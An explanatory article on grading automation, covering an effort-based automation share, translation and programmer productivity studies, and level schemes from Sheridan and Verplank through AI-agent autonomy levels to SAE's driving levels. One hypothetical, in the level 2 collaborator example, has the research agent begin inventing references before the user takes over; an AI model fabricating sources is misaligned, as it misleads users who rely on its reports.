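# Measuring degrees of automation by machine autonomy, output quality and human effort

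## What a scale of automation measures

Automation is the use of a machine to do work that a person would otherwise do. Most automated work still needs somebody to start it, check it, repair the result or step in when something goes wrong, even though people often speak of automation as either present or absent. Engineers, economists and regulators have therefore tried to grade automation, but their scales do not all measure the same thing. Some rank automation by who makes the decisions, while others count the human labour that remains or the number of times a person has to intervene.

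A short translation shows why it isn't enough to say whether a task is automated or not. Suppose a company wants a 1,000-word brochure in French. A program drafts the French text in seconds, and a professional then post-edits it, which means correcting the draft until it is fit to publish. Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, analysed one translation company's records from 2019 to mid-2021, which covered 90 million words and 879 linguists. Across all languages, linguists in the middle half of jobs processed 330 to 820 words an hour without a machine draft and 530 to 1,440 with one. At those speeds, the brochure takes roughly 73 to 182 minutes without the draft and 42 to 113 minutes with it. Either way, a second linguist then revises the text.

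It is unclear whether the translation counts as automated. The machine wrote a version of every sentence, but two people still worked on the text, one of them perhaps for more than an hour. Even the "human" translators in Terribile's data had software that offered them matching sentences from earlier jobs.

### Four things under one label

"Automated" can refer to what a machine can do, what people let it do alone, how good the result is, or how much work is left for people.

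*Capability* is how well a system performs a task when tested. *Autonomy* is how far people allow a system to operate without human involvement. *Output quality* is how good the finished work is, and a *quality threshold* is the standard the work must meet to count as done (for the brochure, that the client can print it). *Human effort* is the time, actions or attention that people still spend on the task, including instructing the machine, checking its output and repairing it.

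The two properties people most often confuse are capability and autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a choice developers make. They describe how developers could give an AI agent (a program that takes actions on a computer, such as browsing or running code) more or less freedom without changing its model, tools or surroundings. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a much weaker one can run unattended if its task is simple and well bounded.

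The oil company ExxonMobil makes the same separation in practice. Its scheme, described in *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), rates each AI system once for what it can do and once for what the company permits it to do. The paper applies the scheme to a data engineering agent that has a high capability rating but that the company deliberately holds to a lower level of autonomy. The two ratings are not fully independent, because a system's capability sets a ceiling on the autonomy the company can permit.

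That connection may be why researchers so often measure capability but report autonomy. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of criteria and benchmarks, most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability tests. A benchmark score can show that an agent finishes a task when left alone, but not whether people leave it alone when they use it at work.

A medical example also shows that a capable system may save no human effort. In *Choose the Right Point On the Automation Spectrum*, Andrew Ng lists several ways for a hospital to use AI on X-rays, including "shadow mode", in which the doctor reads the image and decides while the system records its own diagnosis for later analysis. Even if the system is as accurate as the doctor, it has no say in the patient's care and saves the doctor no time.

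Autonomy also doesn't determine how much human effort remains. An agent could work for two hours without asking a question, then hand over a report that takes a person three hours to check. Another might stop for approval twenty times but need only one click each time.

### The automation share

Of the four, human effort is the easiest to put on a scale with a real zero, provided that the quality threshold stays fixed. Write $q$ for the threshold, $E_0(q)$ for the human effort that the task takes unaided, and $E_1(q)$ for the human effort that it takes with the machine. The automation share is then

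$$a(q) = 1 - \frac{E_1(q)}{E_0(q)}$$

The formula is explanatory, not an established metric, but closely related measures exist. *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (2021) quotes a 2012 definition of productivity that compares how much text an experienced translator can translate in a given time with how much machine output they can edit in that time. The share rearranges that comparison to measure the effort removed.

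Suppose a translator needs 120 minutes to translate the brochure unaided. With the machine, she spends 5 minutes on instructions and a glossary, 25 checking the draft against the English and 15 fixing it, or 45 in total. The share of her time saved is $1 - 45/120$, or 62.5%.

A percentage gain in speed is easily confused with the percentage of time saved, which is smaller. If the machine raises a person's speed by a fraction $g$, the time per document falls by a fraction $g/(1+g)$. Terribile found that post-editing was on average 66% faster than translation without a draft, which corresponds to about 40% less time, though an average of speeds doesn't convert exactly into an average of times. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) reports both figures for its translators, a 172% rise in throughput and a 63% fall in time.

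Counting cases instead of effort misleads in a similar way. In another of Ng's options, the system decides the X-rays it is confident about and passes the rest to a doctor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it decides 80 images out of 100, which would have taken a doctor one minute each, and that the 20 hard ones take six minutes each. The machine has handled 80% of the cases but reduced the doctor's work by only 40%, from 200 minutes to 120.

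The degree of automation depends at least as much on the threshold as on the machine. The figures below are invented, and all are for the same 1,000 words and the same program.

| Quality threshold | Unaided (min) | With the machine (min) | Automation share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague can follow the gist | 80 | 4 | 95% |
| The client can publish it | 120 | 45 | 62.5% |
| Both parties can sign it as a contract | 150 | 165 | −10% |

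The share of work that is automated means very little without the threshold for counting work as automated. For example, "translation is 95% automated" and "the machine makes translation slower" could both be true of the same program in the same week.

The last row is negative because checking and repairing can cost more than doing the work. A simple model shows when. Let instructing and checking take $c$ minutes together, let the output fail the threshold with probability $p$, and assume that the check catches every failure and that a person then redoes the whole job. On average $E_1 = c + pE_0$, and so

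$$a = 1 - p - \frac{c}{E_0}$$

With $c = 30$, $E_0 = 120$ and one failure in four ($p = 0.25$), the share is 50%. The share falls below zero when $c/E_0$ exceeds the success rate $1-p$. For example, using a machine that succeeds four times in five takes more time than it saves if instructing and checking take more than four-fifths as long as the task.

The effort of checking depends on what the checker already knows. *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* offers a plausible guess about why people rarely post-edit machine summaries: the editor would have to read the whole document first, which would cancel most of the effort saved. A doctor correcting a machine-written note of their own consultation can check it from memory.

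Negative shares also occur in real data. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether each task allowed AI tools. Tasks that allowed AI took 19% longer. If completion time stands in for effort and quality was equal, the share is −19%. The programmers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%.

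That result applies to the tools of early 2025, and the follow-up shows how hard the formula's terms are to observe. METR (2026), the AI evaluation organisation that ran the trial, repeated it from August 2025 with newer tools. Tasks with AI now took an estimated 18% less time among ten returning programmers and 4% less among 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so $E_0$ was missing for the tasks on which AI might help most. Some people who ran agents worked on something else while they waited, which made $E_1$ hard to measure. Some programmers also wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so $q$ differed as well.

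A share also depends on the particular machine and the particular person. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators one of 13 language models or no model. Translators worked 12.3% faster for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, and the gains were four times larger for less skilled translators.

### Why levels cannot simply be averaged

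Many schemes describe automation with numbered levels, often from 0 to 5. How those numbers can be used depends on the kind of scale they form. The standard terms for kinds of scale come from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, by the psychologist Stevens (1946). The numbers on an *ordinal* scale give only a rank order, as in Stevens's example of the hardness of minerals. A *ratio* scale has a true zero and equal units, so one value can be double another, as with length or duration.

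Stevens's test is to change the numbers in a way the scale permits and see which conclusions still hold. An ordinal scale permits any relabelling that keeps the order. If one company has three systems at levels 1, 2 and 5, and a second has three at level 3, the averages are 2.67 and 3, so the second company looks more automated. Relabelling level 5 as 10 keeps the order but raises the first company's average to 4.33, so it now looks more automated. The medians remain 2 and 3. The averages change because they depend on the size of the gaps between levels, which an ordinal scale doesn't measure.

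Human effort in minutes is on a ratio scale, so the share does not have this problem, but an average across tasks has to weight each share by the task's unaided effort. For example, the 120-minute brochure has a share of 62.5%, and a 12-minute email that takes 18 minutes with the machine has a share of −50%. Their unweighted average is about 6%, but total effort falls from 132 minutes to 63, which is a share of 52%.

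The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson make a respectable case against treating Stevens's categories as strict rules. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, they argue that people who use the categories to guide data analysis ignore long-standing criticisms and decades of newer methods. Stevens conceded that averaging ranks often leads to fruitful results. But averaging levels requires an extra assumption about the distance between them, which whoever computes the average should state and defend. Some roboticists do average levels. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2023) describes an earlier formula that averages the levels of automation for five parts of problem solving, from defining the problem to verifying the answer. That average is informative only if a one-level increase in one part, such as verification,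 represents as much automation as a one-level increase in another, such as exploration.

*J3016* (2018), from the engineering society SAE, sets out the best-known levels of automation, which run from 0 to 5 and apply to driving systems. It describes the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal" (labels, like the numbers on football shirts), so level 4 is not "better" than level 3, and a level of 2.5 is an error. Since the same document also describes a stepwise progression, it seems fair to read the levels as ordered only by how much of the driving the system takes on.

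AI agents have no agreed scale of either kind. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way to classify or measure degrees of autonomy, and *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) cites critics who regard discrete levels as meaningless or even dangerous. That criticism seems too harsh, because a level can record who is responsible for noticing a failure, which a count of minutes cannot.

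### Equal effort, unequal risk

The share's main weakness is that it counts every minute of human effort equally. Suppose two jobs would each take a person an hour unaided, and each needs six minutes of human effort with a machine. In the first, a translator does a routine check of a finished text at a time that suits her. In the second, a person in a self-driving car takes over the controls for a total of six minutes, in emergencies she cannot predict. Both shares are 90%, even though a delay by the driver could cause a crash and a delay by the translator would only make the text late.

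The second figure also depends on what counts as effort. If the person in the car has to watch the road for the whole hour in case the system fails, and her attention counts as effort, then $E_1$ is 60 minutes and the share is zero. Both counts are defensible, so a published share needs a note on whether it includes standby time.

Whether people can undo a mistake also matters. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent, whose changes a programmer can reverse, with an agent that controls a chemical process, whose commands nobody can take back. Six minutes of supervision might be plenty for the coding agent but too little to be safe for the chemical plant, even though the share would be the same for both.

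### What "full automation" could mean

Taken literally, full automation means that machines do 100% of the work, and nobody instructs, checks, repairs or stands by. Hardly any working definition requires this. At the highest level of permitted autonomy in Zheng and colleagues' scheme, the agent acts without step-by-step supervision, but people write and authorise its policies beforehand. SAE reserves "full driving automation" for systems that can drive wherever a typically skilled person could. A driverless shuttle that can operate only in one city centre therefore does not qualify. A car that can drive throughout the United States still qualifies if only the law prevents it from driving in Canada.

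The law can also keep a person in a process that no longer technically needs one. Suppose a court accepts a translation only with a sworn translator's signature, and that reading and signing take her 2 minutes of the original 120. The share of human time saved is above 98%, but there is still a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act or approve before the output takes effect. Better software will not remove the need for her signature. Accountability can have a similar effect without a statute. *CHORUS* (2026), which presents a translation system built from several AI agents, keeps professional translators in charge of quality partly for that reason.

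Employers can also have a financial reason to keep the last person. If one editor improves an agency's output a little and costs little compared with what the agency earns, the agency has good reason to keep her after machines have taken over everything else. Machines may be able to do 99% of a job long before the last human leaves it, so a forecast of the year of "full automation" is ambiguous unless it is clear which of these two events is meant.

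A high share does not imply less human work in total, either. An agency that translates 100 documents like the brochure each month, at 120 minutes each, needs 200 hours unaided. If using the machine lowers the price and brings in 300 documents, at 45 minutes each, the agency needs 225 hours, although the share on each document is still 62.5%. Total effort rises whenever volume grows by a factor of more than $1/(1-a)$, here about 2.7. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource can increase the total amount that people use. Clients may also expect more polish once it takes less work, and translators then spend part of the time they saved on meeting a higher threshold.

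## Scales based on who decides and who acts

The oldest scales of automation rank systems by how a person and a computer divide the deciding and the acting. They measure autonomy, so a system can rank higher without reducing human effort.

### Ten levels for machines on the sea floor

The best-known of these scales comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). A teleoperator is a vehicle or mechanical arm that a person controls from a distance. Undersea work needed them because divers were close to their depth limit and nobody in 1978 could build a robot that would handle an unfamiliar job on the sea floor alone. Engineers therefore looked for a system in which a computer would make its own decisions for short periods while a person watched, stepped in now and then and reprogrammed it.

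At the time, T. L. Brooks was building such a system at MIT. The operator taught a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt by recording a few positions and commands. The arm then gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. Resistance above a set limit meant the nut was still on the thread, so the arm repeated the cycle. The operator could take back control at any moment by pulling on the control stick. Neither "automated" nor "manual" describes this arm well. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he and Verplank proposed levels to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not.

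Later authors usually quote the ten levels in a revised wording, paraphrased here.

| Level | What the computer does | What is left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Every decision and every action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of possible actions | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one action | Following the suggestion or ignoring it |
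| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Carries out its choice unless the person objects in time | Objecting within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Reading the report |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to | Reading whatever arrives |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Nothing |

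Suppose that the nut has seized. At level 2 the computer lists everything the arm could try, such as more force, a different grip or a cutting tool. At level 3 it shortlists two of these, and at level 4 it recommends cutting. At level 5 the arm cuts if the operator presses a button. At level 6 it cuts after, say, thirty seconds unless the operator stops it. If the operator does nothing, perhaps because she is away, the arm waits at level 5 but cuts at level 6, destroying the bolt.

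From level 7 to level 9, the arm does the same thing to the bolt, and only what the operator learns afterwards changes. The scale therefore measures different things at different levels. The lower levels measure how far the computer narrows the choice, levels 5 and 6 measure consent, and the levels above them mostly measure reporting. There is no obvious way to decide how much reporting equals one step of consent, which is another reason not to average levels.

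The wording also varies between publications. At level 1 in the version on PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, the person does the whole task except the operation itself, which a machine carries out. At level 1 in the version on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, the person has no help at all. Brooks's arm, which repeated steps its operator had chosen, could be at level 1 in PetroWiki's version but not in SKYbrary's. Anyone citing a level number therefore needs to say which version it comes from.

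SKYbrary used the scale to describe air traffic control. Pilots had had autopilots for many years, but controllers had nothing comparable. Decision aids at levels 2 to 5 were only beginning to appear at their workstations.

### One system, four levels

A single number poorly describes a system that detects things well but does not decide what happens next. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own scale from low to high automation, so one system can be high on some and low on others.

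The ten levels are best suited to describing how an action is chosen. Acquiring and analyzing information need a looser scale. A machine that only points a sensor where the operator wants it automates little of the acquisition, while one that filters what the operator sees automates a lot of it. In analysis, extending a trend line is near the low end of the scale, and condensing many readings into one summary is near the high end.

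Andrew Ng's options for reading X-rays are a good test of the idea. A hospital could use the same program as a drafting assistant, in shadow mode (where it only records its diagnoses), or as a filter that signs off images when its confidence is high. The ratings are illustrative.

| Function | Drafting assistant | Shadow mode | Filter, for confident cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring the image | Low | Low | Low |
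| Analysing it | High | High | High |
| Choosing a diagnosis | Level 4 | Level 1 | Level 7 |
| Issuing the report | Level 5 | Level 1 | Level 7 |

The program is equally accurate in all three columns, which differ only in the last two rows. The filter's profile changes from image to image, because the doctor still diagnoses the images for which the program's confidence is low.

Fields that use a single ladder lose this detail. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents for medical imaging, gives three levels. An "assisted" agent drafts reports or suggests findings, and a clinician confirms every decision. A "cooperative" agent breaks the task into parts, uses specialised tools and combines the results, which a clinician reviews before acting. A "fully autonomous" agent would run everything from checking image quality to scheduling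 the follow-up, and would call a person only for exceptions. The survey found no current system that fully reaches this level. In terms of the four functions, the step from assisted to cooperative mostly automates more of the analysis, since a clinician approves the decision at both levels. The step to full autonomy removes that approval and transfers the decision to the agent, a difference the ladder does not show.

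Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model as a tool for design. A designer proposes a level of automation for each function and then asks how it would affect people's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Next, the designer considers the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action. Sheridan and Verplank were less ambitious. In a later book, Sheridan responded to the complaint that the ten levels gave no guidance for design by saying that the original report was never meant to provide any. He had remarked in 2000 that people took the published level descriptions more seriously than anyone had expected.

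In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had also divided the work into functions, but kept a single list of ten levels. The functions are monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Each level specifies whether the person, the computer or both perform each function. In "batch processing", for example, the person generates the options and selects one, and the computer carries it out. In a "rigid system", the computer generates a short list of options, the person must choose from it, and the computer carries out the choice. The other eight levels are manual control, action support, shared control, decision support, blended decision making, automated decision making, supervisory control and full automation.

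Before this list, engineers had mostly given each task either to the person or to the machine. The middle levels were meant to keep operators involved, so that they would know what was going on when the automation failed. But some neighbouring levels differ in the kind of automation as much as in the amount. In a rigid system the person makes the final choice but cannot add an option, while in blended decision making the computer chooses and the person can overrule it, so it isn't obvious which is more automated.

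### Adding the difficulty of the job

ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), a framework that a US working group led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology developed from 2003, rates a system on three axes: how independent it is of people, how complex its mission is and how difficult its environment is. Suppose one robot follows a painted line across a warehouse and another crosses a forest, each for an hour without contacting its operator. ALFUS would rate the forest robot higher, whereas every scale described so far would rate the two about equally.

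This matches the common intuition that the forest robot is "more autonomous", but it mixes autonomy with capability, because a high score on the mission and environment axes mostly reflects what the machine can do. The axes are useful side by side, since an army buying a robot needs to know all three. Combining them into one level means deciding how much weight to give a harder environment relative to fewer calls to the operator, and users with different missions could reasonably choose different weights.

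### The case against levels

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the US Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. It objected that levels lead people to think of autonomy as handing a whole task to a computer, to assume that a vehicle operates at one fixed level, and to treat the levels as steps that engineers should climb in order. A drone's level, for example, can change several times in one flight. It might fly itself between waypoints, need approval before it releases anything, and depend on a pilot to land it. The Board wanted designers to ask instead how people and machines would share the thinking at each stage of a mission.

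Other critics object that a single scale from human control to computer control can't represent systems with a lot of both. Anti-lock brakes are one such system. They release and reapply the brakes many times a second without the driver's approval, which puts them at level 7 or higher on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. They also let the driver steer during an emergency stop, so she has more control over the car than she would with manual brakes.

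In 2018 Kaber, who had helped to write the 1999 taxonomy, published an article questioning the assumptions behind such frameworks, and several researchers published replies. Kaber doubted that experiments supported the frameworks' predictions about human performance as well as many people supposed, and wanted research to move from artificial laboratory tasks to the problems of real operating environments. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed and went further, writing that models of this kind had shown little use in predicting performance in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of people controlling complex industrial processes. They preferred to give designers knowledge that fits the particular problem. Their evidence is serious because the simulators were much closer to real control rooms than most laboratory tasks are, but the full analysis was still in preparation when the reply appeared.

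Endsley defended levels in the same exchange. She argued that designers still have to decide which functions go to the machine and which to the person, whatever vocabulary they use, and that this decision affects how well the person understands the situation. Wickens, who had helped to write the four-function model, also defended its predictions. He had support from a 2014 analysis he wrote with Onnasch and other colleagues, which pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation tended to help when everything worked and to hurt when the automation failed.

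Endsley's point is hard to deny, but it defends only part of what the critics attack. A designer can decide whether the arm waits for approval without believing that level 6 will produce better or worse performance than level 4. Wickens's reply addresses prediction, but many of the pooled experiments used the simplified tasks that Kaber wanted to move away from, so they can't show that the pattern holds in a nuclear control room. It seems reasonable to keep levels as a description of who may do what, and to test any forecast about performance separately, in a setting like the real one.

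### The user's role as the scale

AI agents revived interest in the subject because developers had to decide how often an agent should stop and ask the user. Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role. They illustrate every level with the same agent and the same request. The agent can operate a computer's screen, browse the web, run code and write documents, and the user asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

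At level 1 the user is an *operator* and does the planning. She decides to look for reports first, and the agent suggests search terms when she opens a browser. It summarises a report when she asks, and offers to complete lines of code as she plots data. It takes no action she has not requested or approved.

At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it, and they divide the work. She gives the agent the reading and keeps the hypotheses and data analysis. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells her and she decides to skip it. Both add to a shared document, and she can rewrite anything in it. She can also take over the agent's part at any time, such as when the agent starts inventing references.

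At level 3, the user is a *consultant*. The agent plans and carries out most of the task, but asks her which areas of the literature deserve more attention and whether its references look reliable. If she wants the data analysis to wait, she tells the agent and it revises the plan. She can pause the agent, comment on its document and ask it to redo a step, but she may have no way to take over the work.

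At level 4 the user is an *approver*. The agent shows its plan but doesn't ask for comments. It chooses the datasets itself and interrupts her only when it is stuck or about to do something that needs permission, such as logging in with her password. A level 3 agent might ask her what she needs from the report, whereas this one has already chosen a bullet-pointed summary and asks her to confirm.

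At level 5, the user is an *observer*. The agent works around every obstacle itself and delivers a finished report with code and figures. The user can read its activity log, but her only control is an emergency switch that shuts everything down.

The model, tools and request are the same in all five versions, which supports Feng and colleagues' claim that autonomy is the developer's choice. The claim is right for the lower levels but weaker for the highest. A developer can make an agent fully autonomous, by definition, by removing every way for the user to intervene, but an agent that isn't good enough will then produce a report too bad to use.

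The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy reintroduces capability as a factor. In an *assisted evaluation*, an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as level 5 if it meets a chosen success threshold. If it fails, a user gives approvals in the next round, advice in the one after, and so on until the agent passes. Suppose that an agent scores 70% alone, 85% with approvals and 95% with advice. It is at level 5 if the threshold is 70%, level 4 if it is 80% and level 3 if it is 90%, even though the agent and its design stay the same. If an agent that has no way to receive help fails alone, the test can't give it any level, although the definition puts it at level 5.

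The roles also don't measure human effort, even roughly. For Feng and colleagues, a user is anyone or anything that makes the first request, including another AI agent. Two programs that consult each other all day are therefore at level 2 or 3, even if no person is involved.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" suggests that an independent body could issue *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. The developer would have to show that the agent stays at or below that level, and would have to renew the certificate if the tools or environment changed. The paper also argues that a lower level does not necessarily mean a lower risk. If a level 5 agent can earn money by itself and a level 4 agent needs only one simple approval to do the same, the two are about equally dangerous.

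### Scales that tie autonomy to capability

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, mainly ranks AI systems by how well and how generally they perform. It also adds six levels of autonomy, from no AI through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to AI as an agent, and links each to the capability that makes it possible. A more capable system does not have to be given more autonomy, since people may still prefer to use it as a tool. The disagreement with Feng and colleagues is therefore narrower than it looks, because Morris and colleagues consider which arrangements a system is good enough for, while Feng and colleagues consider which of them the developer has chosen.

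The two schemes differ more in vocabulary than in the views behind them. Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for an AI that helps when a person asks, while Feng and colleagues use it for a user whom the AI asks for help. A vendor who advertises an agent at the "consultant level" could mean either.

Several other scales borrow from the levels of driving automation in SAE's J3016. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* adapts them for autonomy, one of four properties it uses to describe an agent. The others are efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings), the complexity of its goals and the range of tasks it can do. This is closer to the four-function model than to a single scale, because each agent gets a profile that lets a regulator see which property is causing concern.

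Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, gives an everyday example for most levels. Level 0 is a factory arm that repeats fixed motions even when the part is missing. Level 1 is a grammar checker that only suggests corrections, and level 2 is a robot vacuum cleaner that needs help after a pause. Level 3 is a surgical robot that stitches a wound but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. Level 4 is a warehouse robot that supervisors can override. Level 5 is an imagined farm manager that plans planting, irrigation and harvests with no human oversight. The factory arm is at level 0 even though it can run all night with nobody near it, because autonomy in Mirsky's scheme requires the machine to make decisions, and the arm makes none.

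*A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scale for agents that manage and analyse data, in which each step up also requires a new ability. A level 1 agent answers questions, a level 2 agent can use tools and react to what it finds, and a level 3 agent can design a whole sequence of work under supervision. A level 4 agent works unsupervised and finds problems worth investigating by itself, and a level 5 agent invents new methods. A simple program that cleans a database every night and accepts no input from anyone would be close to the bottom of this scale. It would be at or near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, judging by their example of an unsupervised agent that only does calculations.

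### Would two readers agree on a level?

Suppose a company uses a coding agent. A programmer describes a bug, and the agent plans a repair, edits a separate copy of the program and runs the tests. It asks permission before it installs anything. When it finishes, it proposes the change and waits for the programmer to accept it, leave comments for the agent or edit the code herself. Two careful people could rate this agent as follows.

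| Scale | One reader | Another reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 5, because the change takes effect only if the programmer approves | 7, because the agent edits and tests its copy first and reports afterwards |
| Feng and colleagues | 4, because she mostly approves finished work | 3, because she can comment and ask for changes |
| Mirsky | 3, because it works alone until it needs her | 4, because it works continuously and she can override it |

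A third reader could argue for level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale, since the programmer is free to edit the agent's work. These readers all understand the definitions, but they rate different actions or give different weight to what the programmer can do and what she usually does. The rating also depends on settings, because the programmer can make the agent more autonomous by switching off its requests for permission, without any decision by its developer.

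Real products raise the same difficulty. Feng and colleagues place 14 systems on their scale, based on public releases and demonstrations up to June 2025. They put the coding agents from GitHub and Replit at level 3, and Devin and SWE-agent, which also write code from a request, at level 4. They report no test of whether independent raters would choose the same levels, though the ratings may have been right for the products at the time.

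Such a test would be cheap. Two people rate the same systems separately, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects their agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of systems the two raters agree on, and $p_e$ is the proportion they would agree on by chance, given how often each of them uses each level. If they agree on 12 systems out of 20 and would agree on 30% by chance, kappa is $(0.6 - 0.3)/(1 - 0.3)$, or about 0.43, a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. A weighted version treats a disagreement between levels 2 and 4 as worse than one between 3 and 4. Whoever uses it must decide how much worse, and so must assume distances between levels, which an ordinal scale doesn't specify.

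Raters who start from different ideas of autonomy will disagree more. *Defining AI Agents* defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without outside guidance, so a rater who follows that definition would ignore the approval step. The same review quotes OpenAI's definition of agents, which centers on accomplishing tasks independently, and Anthropic's, which centers on a language model directing its own process and use of tools. It also describes a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users of agents misunderstood when they needed to take over, so the role they played differed from the one the developer intended.

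Even if every rater agreed on an agent's level, the level would not show how much people do. Suppose two companies run the coding agent and every rater puts both at level 4. At one company, the programmers read each change line by line and send a third of them back. At the other, they press "approve" within seconds, which Feng and colleagues call rubber stamping and list as an unsolved problem for agents at this level. The second company's agent is nominally at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but in practice it is hard to distinguish from level 7. Telling the two companies apart would require checking the logs for how long each approval took, how many changes the programmers sent back and how many approved changes later broke something.

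## The six levels of driving automation

Anyone who rates a coding agent has to choose between the use its developers intended and how people actually use it. Under SAE's standard J3016, first published in 2014, a driving system's level depends only on its intended use. The manufacturer decides what the system does and what the person must do, and the level follows from that division. The definitions below come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the edition that applied until September 2026.

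### Dividing up the driving

SAE uses the term *dynamic driving task* for the work that a driver and a system can share. It consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signalling to other people with lights, the horn or gestures. The task excludes choosing a destination and a time to leave, so a car can perform all of it without deciding where to go.

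Watching and responding together make up *object and event detection and response*. If a child runs into the road, it includes noticing that something is there, recognising it as a child, preparing to brake and braking. A system can hold its lane and speed without being able to do this reliably.

Each system also has an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which its maker designed it to work. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles an hour.

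When part of the system fails, or the car is about to leave its domain, a person or the system has to perform the *fallback*. A person can either take over the driving or bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. A system that performs the fallback tries to bring the car to such a stop. It might pull onto the shoulder and switch on the hazard lights, or just stop in its lane. A system that can drive can't necessarily perform the fallback. For example, one that drives well in traffic jams may have no safe way to stop if its radar fails where the road has no shoulder.

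### Five questions

SAE's criteria for assigning a level amount to five yes-or-no questions. A system's level is the one listed beside the first question whose answer is no, or level 5 if all five answers are yes.

| Question | Level if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the system steer or control speed on a sustained basis? | 0 |
| Does it do both at once? | 1 |
| Does it also do all the detection and response? | 2 |
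| Does it also perform the fallback in every case, without a person? | 3 |
| Can it drive in all conditions that a typical driver could manage? | 4 |

"Sustained" means that the system keeps working from one event to the next and responds to each. Anti-lock brakes, which would be level 7 or higher on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, act only briefly and are therefore level 0 here. Ordinary cruise control is also level 0, because it holds its speed even if the car ahead slows down.

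Adaptive cruise control brakes and accelerates to keep the car at a distance from the one ahead, but the driver steers, so it is level 1. The driver also has to supervise it and brake if the car gets too close to another, for example on a bend.

A hands-free motorway system steers and controls speed while the driver's hands are in her lap. If the manual requires her to keep watching the road because the system may not recognise a mattress in the lane, she is completing the detection and response, so the system is level 2. Taking her hands off the wheel doesn't change the level, because none of the five questions is about hands.

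The same car on the same road could be level 2, 3 or 4, depending on how its maker intended to divide the driving between the driver and the system. At level 3 the driver may stop watching the road, and the system asks her to take over if it reaches something it can't handle, such as a crash scene. At level 4 she may fall asleep. If she doesn't wake before the motorway ends, the system brings the car to a minimal risk condition by itself. Until something goes wrong, the car might move in exactly the same way at all three levels.

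For a driverless taxi that serves part of a city, the answers are four yeses and then a no, so it is level 4. People may still help it remotely. In another of SAE's examples, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through its cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to go on. The system still does all the driving, so this help does not change the vehicle's level. But if the design relied on a remote person to perform the fallback, by steering the taxi to the kerb after a failure, the taxi would be level 3, even with nobody inside. In SAE International's interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the chair of the J3016 committee counted the definitions of remote assistance and remote driving among that year's more important changes.

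The level does not measure the human effort of remote assistance. AVSC (2026), an industry consortium for automated vehicle safety, published guidance for companies on training, qualifying and periodically retraining remote assistants, and on the assistants' well-being. The effort also depends on the number of people per vehicle. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide that its author compiled with language models and does not present as authoritative, describes Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles. They require one remote safety officer per vehicle by default, or one for every three with special approval. If an officer's standby time counts as effort, and each hour a vehicle is on the road would otherwise take an hour of a driver's time, the automation share is zero with one officer per vehicle and 67% with one for every three, even though the level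 is the same.

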